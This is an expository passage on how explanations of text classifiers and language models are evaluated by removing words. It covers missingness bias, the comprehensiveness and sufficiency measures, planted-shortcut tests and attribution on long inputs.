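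The two Wikipedia classifiers perform almost equally well, scoring 90.3 and 90.7 on a standard measure of accuracy. But as words are removed, one nearly always changes its label at some point and the other hardly ever does. If their highlights differ, the reason may be how each handles the placeholder, so the difference doesn't show that they rely on different words in complete comments.

RoBERTa's behaviour on these comments is arguably the better of the two, because about 91% of them are not toxic, and removing words from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it offensive. Crothers and colleagues suggest that this stability is a strength because it also makes a classifier harder to fool.

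They also measured how far replacing words moved the texts' internal vectors away from those of the training data. Replacing two words moved the vectors a long way in film reviews, which averaged 12 tokens, but had little effect in toxicity comments, which averaged 97. This is somewhat reassuring for removing single words from long documents, but much less so for explaining a classifier of short messages.

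### Realistic replacements

One remedy is to fill the gap with text that could plausibly have been there. If $q(w)$ is the probability that a replacement model gives to the word $w$ in position $i$, the score becomes

$$s_i = f_c(x) - \sum_w q(w)\, f_c(x \text{ with } w \text{ in position } i)$$

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* takes a similar average, using the language model's own probabilities. However, the result depends on $q$. Suppose a classifier gives "The film is not funny" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but only 0.02 when "very" or "really" replaces "not". If the replacement model gives "not" a probability of 30% and splits the rest between the other two words, the average is 0.30 and "not" scores 0.65. If it gives "not" 60%, the average is 0.58 and the score is only 0.37, even though the classifier is the same.

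In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) use a cruder method, filling the gaps with tokens from other texts in the dataset after excluding words that tend to indicate a label. This keeps the original length but does not produce fluent sentences. They admit that the new words may still carry some information about the label.

### Training a classifier to accept gaps

Another remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens missing and keep the original label. Classifiers trained this way were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary classifiers on texts with missing tokens. Their accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. The differences between removal operations almost disappeared, although zero vectors were still 2.2 points worse than hidden attention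 when 80% of the tokens were missing. Hase and colleagues recommend this training for anyone who plans to explain a classifier by removing tokens, but they cannot guarantee that it removes all influence of the random seed.

In their RoBERTa study, Madsen and colleagues masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch. They reported no loss of accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger version of RoBERTa was sometimes unstable on two artificial datasets.

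Two checks tested whether the models had learned to handle masks. The first masked every token, which leaves only the length of the text. A sensible classifier should then do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. Classifiers trained with masks reached that level, but ordinary ones did worse. The second was a statistical test that compared the models' internal activity on masked test texts with their activity on masked validation texts. It consistently found no difference only for models trained with masks, though this does not prove that there is none.

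Feng and colleagues had earlier trained their models to be unsure about the words left after input reduction. This raised the average number of words left from 2.3 to 5.0 for questions about a paragraph, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 for SNLI. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed.

All of these methods produce a new classifier, so its highlights do not explain decisions the old one has already made. A company that has not yet released its classifier can avoid this problem by training it to accept gaps and using that version for both decisions and explanations. If it trains a second copy only to produce highlights, they will explain the copy's behaviour rather than that of the classifier making the decisions. Basu and Chakraborty make a similar objection to an evaluation method that fine-tunes the model on altered texts, because an auditor needs to know about the classifier in use.

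The gaps used in training also have to match those used in the explanation. Masking random tokens leaves gaps throughout a text, whereas removing a sentence or paragraph leaves one long gap. A classifier might learn to handle the first kind and still behave oddly on the second, so a developer who explains predictions by removing whole sentences would do well to remove whole sentences in training too.

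### Correcting the output instead

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the classifier alone and correct its output. They call the distortion "missingness bias" and measure it by how much the mix of predicted classes changes when random parts of the inputs are missing:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c P_{\text{altered}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{altered}}(c)}{P_{\text{original}}(c)}$$

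Here $P(c)$ is the share of inputs that get the label $c$. If a classifier labels half of the original inputs "healthy" but 80% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.19. The bias is zero if these shares stay the same.

Sridhar and colleagues replace the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that altered inputs recover their original labels as often as possible. The correction works better when it is fitted separately for different amounts of missing text. They report that it is often more effective than retraining the whole model and takes a tiny fraction of the computation. It requires the logits, so it cannot be used with models that return only text.

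For leave-one-out, the benefit may be smaller than the fall in bias suggests. With two classes, the simplest correction of this kind changes the log-odds from $d$ to $ad + b$, where $a > 0$. Applying it to every text with one block missing can change the size and sign of the scores but not their order. The correction should matter more for LIME and Shapley values, which compare texts with very different amounts missing.

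Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer could hide a classifier's use of attributes such as race or gender by making it behave differently on altered inputs.

### What changes with large language models

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 do not show that the problem of gaps has gone away with large language models, although it is plausible that gaps affect them less. These models are trained on enormous collections of text that include typing errors, broken formatting and sentences cut off in the middle. Text with a gap should therefore be closer to their training data than to that of an encoder fine-tuned on a few thousand tidy reviews.

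Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, replacing words with a made-up placeholder. Even after they fine-tuned it on questions with about half the words replaced, the bias was 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other. However, a made-up placeholder is fairly disruptive, and a model might perform better if the words were simply deleted.

Researchers disagree about whether placeholders suit models that write text from left to right. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and claims that this introduces no out-of-distribution effects. Basu and Chakraborty avoid masks with these models because they find that masks lead to degenerate output. Most such models never learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, so the claim that a mask is neutral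 needs to be tested for each model. In their RoBERTa study, Madsen and colleagues mention a possible compromise, which is to tell the model in the prompt that some text may be redacted and how the gaps are marked.

Language models may also handle a marked gap differently from an unmarked one. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can find lines missing from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. They do this poorly, but better when a placeholder marks each gap. After a plain deletion, a model may well treat the shortened text as complete. Deletion therefore suits a user who wants to know how the model would have classified an email that never contained the deleted sentence. A placeholder shows that something is missing, which may itself make the email look suspicious.

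Basu and Chakraborty compared deleting tokens with replacing them with tokens from other texts, using seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In both cases, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest. They then counted how often these tokens preserved more of the model's original score than a random set of the same size. A result near 50% means that the explanation did no better than chance.

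| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, relation between two sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, relation between two sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the first row, the same explanation looks very good under one operation and worse than chance under the other. For explanations based on attention, switching operations moved 5 of 28 results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The median gap was much smaller, at 1.7 percentage points on short texts. They recommend using both operations and treating a large gap as a measure of uncertainty. The same check is easy to apply to leave-one-out scores, and the gaps should usually be smaller there because far less of the text is missing.

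*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found less sensitivity to how tokens are removed. It compared methods for scoring tokens, first replacing tokens with zero vectors and then with padding, the filler that brings texts to a common length. On Llama and Qwen models, the new methods ranked the same relative to the older ones with either replacement. But both replacements put an empty placeholder in the same position, so switching between them is a milder test than switching from deleting tokens to substituting other words.

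Very capable models can often work out what is missing, which raises another difficulty. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave language models 50 programming problems and deleted more of each description in each of ten rounds. By the end, between about 65% and 90% of the words were gone, depending on which of the paper's two accounts of the procedure is right. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still wrote working programs about 85% of the time, roughly as often as with the full description. When the researchers also replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one, the median success rate fell to 65%.

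The models had probably recognised well-known problems from the name and the remaining code. This resembles input reduction, except that here the models' confidence was justified. As with the repeated prize offer, leave-one-out would give most sentences in such a description a score near zero, whether or not the model used them when they were present. The same could happen when a model classifies familiar material, such as a famous film or a widely copied scam.

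A few developers now build tolerance of gaps into the model from the start. Andreas Madsen, who led the RoBERTa study, has since trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with colleagues at Guide Labs. During pretraining, the software masks anything from none to all of the tokens and the model learns to restore them, so a masked token is a familiar input that means "no information here". The company aims to meet its own validity condition this way. By its own figures, the model's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Random masking in pretraining does not guarantee a sensible response when a user removes an entire paragraph.

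## Measuring faithfulness by removing the highlighted text

Researchers also remove text to judge explanations from any method. If the highlighted words drove a decision, the classifier should become less confident without them and stay confident when given only those words. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues turned these expectations into two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency respectively, as part of the ERASER benchmark. *Towards Transparent AI*, a 2025 survey, still describes both as widely adopted.

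Let $f_c$ be the probability of the class $c$ that the classifier predicts for the full text $x$, let $e$ be the highlighted text, and let $x \setminus e$ be the rest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus e)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(e)$$

Suppose a filter gives an email a 0.95 probability of being spam. Without the highlighted words the probability is 0.60, and with only the highlighted words it is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 (higher is better), and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 (lower is better). The highlighted words alone give nearly the original probability. But the probability stays above 0.5 without them, so the unmarked text probably contains some evidence of spam too.

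Some papers use other conventions. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* measures how much of a language model's answer remains after each removal, so a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

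The two measures can disagree about the same highlights. The table shows both for the emails with the repeated prize offer and the locked account, assuming the harmless text around the two sentences has no effect. Log-odds of 3 and −2 correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.12.

| Email | Highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prize offer | A only | 0 | 0 |
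| Repeated prize offer | A and B | 0.83 | 0 |
| Locked account and link | A only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Locked account and link | A and B | 0.83 | 0 |

One copy of the prize offer has perfect sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness in the table, while the reverse is true of the sentence about the locked account. Because the two measures can disagree like this, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats them as separate criteria, along with infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict changes in the model's output.

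### Averages and label changes

Both measures depend on how much text is highlighted. Highlighting the whole email gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 and tells the reader nothing. Researchers therefore rank the blocks by importance, remove more and more of them, and average the results. If $x_{-(1 \dots k)}$ is the text after $k$ removal steps, the average over $K$ steps is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[f_c(x) - f_c(x_{-(1 \dots k)})\bigr]$$

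AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". It is roughly the area between the original probability and the falling curve on a graph of probability against the amount of text removed. If four steps lower the probability by 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.55 from its original value, the AOPC is their average, 0.30. Sufficiency can be averaged in the same way by keeping the top-ranked blocks instead of removing them.

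The steps vary between papers. Hase and colleagues use 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, while Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, remove one word at a time until nothing is left. Scores computed with different steps are not comparable. Most papers calculate scores from probabilities, which change very little when a classifier is confident. Hase and colleagues repeated part of their work with log-odds on two datasets and found the same trends.

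Other measures count changes of label. The decision-flip rate is the share of $M$ texts whose label changes when the top-ranked block is removed:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x^{(m)}_{-\text{top}}) \neq g(x^{(m)})\bigr]$$

Here $g$ gives the predicted label, and the bracket is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. A related measure is the fraction of words that must be deleted before the label changes, where lower is better. Zhou and Shah applied both measures to a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews. Deleting LIME's top-ranked word changed the label in 25.5% of reviews, against 3.4% for a random word. When words were deleted in LIME's order, the label changed after an average of 28.1% of them had been removed, against 72.3% in random order.

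### Why leave-one-out passes its own test

If the highlighted text is a single block, its comprehensiveness equals its leave-one-out score, as long as both calculations use the same removal operation and the same output. The block with the highest leave-one-out score therefore has the highest comprehensiveness of any single block. In the three-sentence spam email, the prize offer had a score of 0.222 in probability, and no method can find a single sentence that scores higher. This would be true even if the filter was reacting to the gap left by the removal and not to the missing offer, so a high score here is not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

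Zhou and Shah prove two results of this kind. The first concerns the correlation between a method's ranking of words and the effects of deleting each word alone, where leave-one-out scores 1.000 and LIME scores 0.527. The second is that leave-one-out has the highest possible flip rate for deleting a single word, which is correct when there are two classes. Its flip rate on the film reviews was 26.4%, so no single deletion could have changed the label in the other 73.6%.

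The flip-rate result does not always hold with more than two classes. Suppose a ticket has probabilities of 0.40 for "billing", 0.35 for "technical" and 0.25 for "other". Removing one sentence might change them to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which leaves the label as "billing". Removing another might change them to 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22, which switches the label to "technical" even though the probability of "billing" fell by less.

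The guarantee also doesn't hold when more than one block is removed. Averaged over all removal steps, leave-one-out had a comprehensiveness of 0.509 on the film reviews, well below LIME's 0.682, probably because leave-one-out misses repeated evidence.

Other tests are circular in a similar way. Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers check whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline. Shapley values and integrated gradients pass this test because they are built to satisfy it.

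If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, one can search directly for the explanation that scores best on them. Zhou and Shah did this with a beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, against 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, in about the same time. They recommend using the search directly. They also note that any measure can be turned into an explanation method and vice versa, so a high score may show only that the method and the measure define importance in similar ways.

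Zhou and Shah found little sign that their search exploited quirks of the measure it optimised. Its rankings needed the fewest deletions to change a label, 25.2% of the words, although the search had not optimised for that. On another measure, which checks whether confidence rises steadily as words are added from least to most important, random rankings beat every real method. Zhou and Shah attribute this to a flaw in that measure.

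### Random search against LIME

Hase and colleagues had already compared search with other methods in 2021, using BERT classifiers. Each method could use about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Random search tries sets of tokens of the permitted size and keeps the one with the best score. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets, repeatedly swaps tokens in and out, and keeps a swap only if it improves the score. The table gives results for ordinary classifiers, in percentage points.

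| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | −7.4 | −10.2 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

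A negative sufficiency means the classifier was more confident with only the selected tokens than with the full text. When the classifiers trained to handle gaps are included, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, though one margin was only 0.07 points. LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in 7 of 10. Local search was best on sufficiency in all 10 comparisons and on comprehensiveness in 9.

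The budgets were less equal than they look because each score is an average over four explanation lengths. A search needs a new run for each length, while one LIME ranking works for all four, so the searches used about 4,000 passes per text and LIME about 1,000. When Hase and colleagues gave the searches 250 passes per length, search did better in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME in 8.

This does not mean that LIME is worse than highlighting random words. Random search tests every set it draws against the measure and keeps the best one. LIME scores words individually, and when words interact, the highest-scoring ones may not form the best set. The shortfall was also modest for short film reviews, the one case where the best possible score is known, because Hase and colleagues could test every set of tokens. There, LIME came within 2.9 points of the best sufficiency and 3.9 points of the best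 comprehensiveness.

The result shows a weakness in the measure, because a search can reach the top score without modeling how the classifier works. An average SNLI input has about 24 tokens, so keeping 5% of them, rounded up, means keeping two. There are only 276 possible pairs, so a search with 1,000 tries can check nearly all of them. The search may also settle on a fragment that happens to make the classifier confident, like the single word "did" left from the question about Tesla.

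Hase and colleagues discuss a related objection by De Cao and colleagues, who trained a model to decide whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer, so a search for a sufficient explanation can return just that digit, even though the model evidently counts every 8. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, not the search. That seems right, but it implies that sufficiency does not capture everything people mean by "the words a model used".

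Scores were often much worse for classifiers trained to handle text with gaps. On BoolQ, random search's comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar fragments make it easier to push a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1, so a high score may come partly from how unfamiliar the text is. However, the comparison is between different models, which is a separate problem.

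### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Normalized AOPC* that the best and worst possible scores differ between models. They demonstrate this with two models that only add up fixed points for four words, so the correct importance of each word is known.

| Points for the four words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
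| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Removing the words in the first model's input one by one, starting with the most important, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For sufficiency, Edin and colleagues remove the least important words first. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but the second model scores better on both measures because it relies mostly on one word.

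Comprehensiveness also depends on how words interact. In another pair of examples, a model that needs only one word from each of two pairs can score at most 0.60, while one that needs both words can score 0.925. The repeated prize offer and the locked account follow the same two patterns.

The limits also vary between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on one set of film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

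Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal gives for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both models in the table then get a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 and a perfect sufficiency of 0. (The equation in the main text of the paper subtracts the maximum in the numerator, which would give values from −1 to 0. The paper's algorithm has the version above.)

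Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is possible only for very short texts. For longer texts, the paper uses a beam search like Zhou and Shah's. Keeping five partial orders was enough on most datasets, but news articles needed 1,000. Even with five, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

They then compared the rankings before and after rescaling, using BERT-size models and GPT-2. In the table, 1 means the order stayed the same.

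| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Rescaling usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of explanation methods within a model. Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception, although the paper describes the pattern as consistent across all datasets. The method rankings are more stable partly because rescaling cannot change the order of the methods for a single model and text. It can affect their overall ranking only by giving some texts more weight in the average.

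Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared raw scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. The same caution applies to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which uses both measures to study how removing attention layers from large language models affects the faithfulness of explanations. A model with fewer layers may well have different limits.

Rescaling does not remove every difference between models. On longer Yelp reviews, the best method still had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, though both were trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the assumptions of explanation methods less well. Masking may also affect it differently, since the limits used for rescaling come from masked texts too.

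### Raising the scores without better highlights

Hsia and colleagues showed that a classifier's developer can raise its faithfulness scores without changing any prediction or highlight. They trained a second program to recognise whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or a text with the highlights missing, and put this program in front of a BERT classifier. Complete texts go to the classifier. For the highlighted words alone, the program outputs a probability of 1 for the predicted label, and for a text with the highlights missing, it outputs 0.

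The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews, with the top tenth of the tokens highlighted.

| Highlights chosen by | Original classifier | With the added program |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's accuracy on complete reviews did not change. Random highlights with the added program scored higher than any real method without it. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, mainly because the original classifier already had an average confidence of 86% when given only the highlighted words.

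The experiment is easiest to interpret for attention and integrated gradients, because they do not delete words. LIME and leave-one-out do, so the added program could alter the highlights themselves if someone ran these methods on the combined system. Few developers would cheat like this, but the result shows that the scores depend little on how a classifier handles complete texts.

Using a separate model to judge the highlights does not solve the problem either. EVAL-X trains such a model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the correct label from the highlights alone. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review most strongly associated in the training data with the classifier's label, using no other information about the classifier. From these highlights, the EVAL-X model still predicted the correct label 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's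 92.5% on full reviews to pass.

This seems to contradict Zhou and Shah, who found that optimising the scores did little harm. But Zhou and Shah searched for better highlights for a fixed classifier, while Hsia and colleagues kept the same highlights and changed how the system responds to incomplete texts.

### Removing text by degrees

The usual measures treat each word as either highlighted or not, so two methods that highlight the same words get the same score even if they rank those words differently. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) instead randomly set entries of every word's vector to zero, and how many depends on the word's importance. For comprehensiveness, a word with an importance of 0.8 loses about 80% of its entries and a word with 0.1 loses about 10%. For sufficiency, the first word keeps about 80% and the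 second keeps about 10%.

The test for each measure was how often it rated a real explanation as more faithful than random scores for the same text. Graded removal raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, averaged over five explanation methods and four datasets. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text.

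A coin toss would score 0.5, so even the improved figures are poor. The original figures may be so low because of ties. The formulas count any rise in probability as zero, so a real and a random explanation can both score exactly zero, which the test counts as a failure. Graded removal affects every word and probably produces fewer ties, which could account for part of the improvement. Zhao and Aletras also expect partly erased words to be less disruptive than missing ones. That is plausible, but a half-empty vector is also an unfamiliar input. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

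### Which comparisons the scores support

Highlighting some words implies that the classifier's output depends more on them than on the others. The argument for these measures is that removing the highlighted words can prove this wrong. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.525, while plain gradients scored 0.327, not far above the 0.218 for random rankings. Neither gradient method chooses words by deleting them, so this comparison avoids the circularity that favours leave-one-out. This is reasonable evidence that integrated gradients better identified the words this classifier's output depended on.

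Such comparisons are much safer when the model is kept fixed, because the same limits then apply to every method. The removal operation, the texts and the amount removed must also be the same. Walker and Ewetz compared their methods this way, and tracing influence through the written reasoning improved the scores by 11% on average for two 8-billion-parameter language models. The comparison can still be somewhat unfair, because different highlights leave behind different fragments, and some of these may be more unusual inputs for the model than others.

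The scores are much weaker evidence of faithfulness for a method that uses the same removals as the test. If a local search scores highest on comprehensiveness, it is good at finding sets of words with high comprehensiveness, which may be exactly what a user needs when deciding which words to delete. To claim that its highlights are more faithful in general, its developers would need a test that the search did not optimise for, such as one on a classifier with a planted shortcut.

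A raw score is hard to interpret without the model's limits, and comparing raw scores between models can be misleading. Suppose a company has two equally accurate spam filters and, hoping for more faithful explanations, picks the one whose highlights have a comprehensiveness of 0.6 over the one with 0.3. The company may just have picked the filter that relies on fewer words, which a spammer might find easier to evade.

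## Tests with a known answer, and agreement between methods

When researchers score highlights by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they don't know which words the classifier really used. To test explanations against a known answer, they can train a classifier to rely on a few words they chose, confirm that it does, and then check whether an explanation ranks those words at the top.

Real classifiers sometimes have faults of this kind. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies in which BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of a review when it contained a rating, such as "3 out of 10" or "7 / 10". Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, because it works on the training data but will probably fail on slightly different texts, such as reviews with ratings out of five.

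### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They used made-up tokens that never occurred in the original texts, here called P, N and K, and tested three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: P makes the label positive and N makes it negative.
- Token in context: P or N decides the label, but only if K is also in the text.
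- Ordered pair: P and N both appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The second and third kinds resemble ratings, since a "3" says little about a film unless "out of 10" follows it.

To make each synthetic example, they took a text from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label to the one the shortcut required. These examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts and kept the label, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

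They trained BERT and an LSTM on the mixed data, then tested them on new texts that all contained the shortcut. Accuracy was at least 99.7% for every combination of model, dataset and shortcut. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in them predicted the label. On ordinary texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points or less.

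This is very strong evidence that the models relied on the single tokens. The evidence is weaker for the two-token shortcuts, because every test text contained both tokens. A model that ignored K, or used only the first token of an ordered pair, would also have scored 100%. The training data made this less likely, but accuracy on these texts cannot rule it out. So if an explanation finds only one of the two tokens, the model may have relied less on the other.

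### Which methods found the planted tokens

For a shortcut of $k$ tokens, Bastings and colleagues measured the share of them that were among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of shortcut tokens in the top } k}{k}$$

The table averages this over the three datasets. "Gradient size" is the length of a token's gradient vector, which ignores whether the token counts for or against the label. The baseline for integrated gradients was either a zero vector or a placeholder (the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM). LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

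| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
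| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A random ranking scored 0.10 or less in every test, so all these methods did better than chance. But the best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this explanation.

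The kind of shortcut mattered too. Gradient times input was perfect on single tokens in the LSTM, but in long film reviews its precision was only 0.35 when the shortcut was a token in context. A developer who had tested it only on single tokens would have trusted it far too much.

Small differences in settings had large effects. Some researchers average the entries of a gradient vector instead of taking its length, which lets positive and negative entries cancel. A gradient of (3, −3) averages to zero, although the score is sensitive to both entries. For BERT and single tokens in short reviews, averaging lowered the precision from 0.99 to 0.41. Bastings and colleagues attribute another team's success rate of only 12–13% at finding single-token shortcuts to this setting. Averaging can hardly be the whole reason, since it still reached 41% in Bastings and colleagues' own test.

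LIME did better on BERT with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, probably because fine-tuning included the first but not the second. For ordered pairs in long reviews, increasing the number of altered copies from 100 to 1,000 raised LIME's precision on BERT from 0.44 to 0.70, but using 3,000 copies raised it only to 0.71.

Precision does not show how far down the ranking a missing token was. With LIME and BERT, precision for the token-in-context shortcut in long reviews was 0.77, but a reader would have needed to check the top 97 tokens on average to find both parts of the shortcut. A display of the top ten tokens would often have shown only one part.

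LIME was the only method in the study that removes text, so the results do not directly show how well leave-one-out would do. Leave-one-out would probably miss some single-token shortcuts. If a review is already enthusiastic and the token P also pushes the prediction toward positive, deleting P may barely change the score, as with deleting one copy of a repeated prize offer. Leave-one-out should do better on two-token shortcuts that contradict the review, because deleting either token stops the shortcut from applying.

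### A password hidden in a long text

BERT and the LSTM are old models, and even the long reviews averaged only about 200 tokens. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested explanations of large language models on much longer inputs. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long passage about other things, then asked for the password after the passage. Once they had confirmed that the model answered correctly, they scored each token's influence on the answer.

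They measured the share of the total score that went to relevant text:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{total score of the instructions, secret sentence and question}}{\text{total score of all tokens}}$$

The table gives hit ratios for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, AtMan weakens the attention paid to each token, and AT2 learns from removal experiments how to combine attention weights. ABO, which Zhang and colleagues propose, searches for the smallest increases in attention that make the model's answer more likely and uses these increases as scores. The last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, show how many times higher the average relevant token scored than the average irrelevant one.

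| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | Relevant / irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient size | 11.5% | 8.2% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 14.8% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 16.7% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
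| AT2 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 31.7% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods collapse on long inputs and that several approach random performance beyond 2,000 tokens. The two gradient methods fit this description by 4,000 tokens. The other methods also have much lower hit ratios on long inputs, but so does a method that gives every token the same score, because the relevant text makes up a smaller part of the input.

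The hit ratio can fall as a text gets longer, even if the ranking stays perfect, because the small scores of irrelevant tokens add up. Suppose a text has 75 relevant tokens, and each scores ten times as much as any irrelevant token. The hit ratio is 45% if the text has 1,000 tokens but only 16% if it has 4,000. Judging by the last two columns, AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant tokens slightly better in the longer text. On Mistral-7B, AT2's hit ratio fell from 20.4% at 1,000 tokens to 5.6% at 10,000, but the average relevant token went from scoring about three times as much as an irrelevant one to about eight times.

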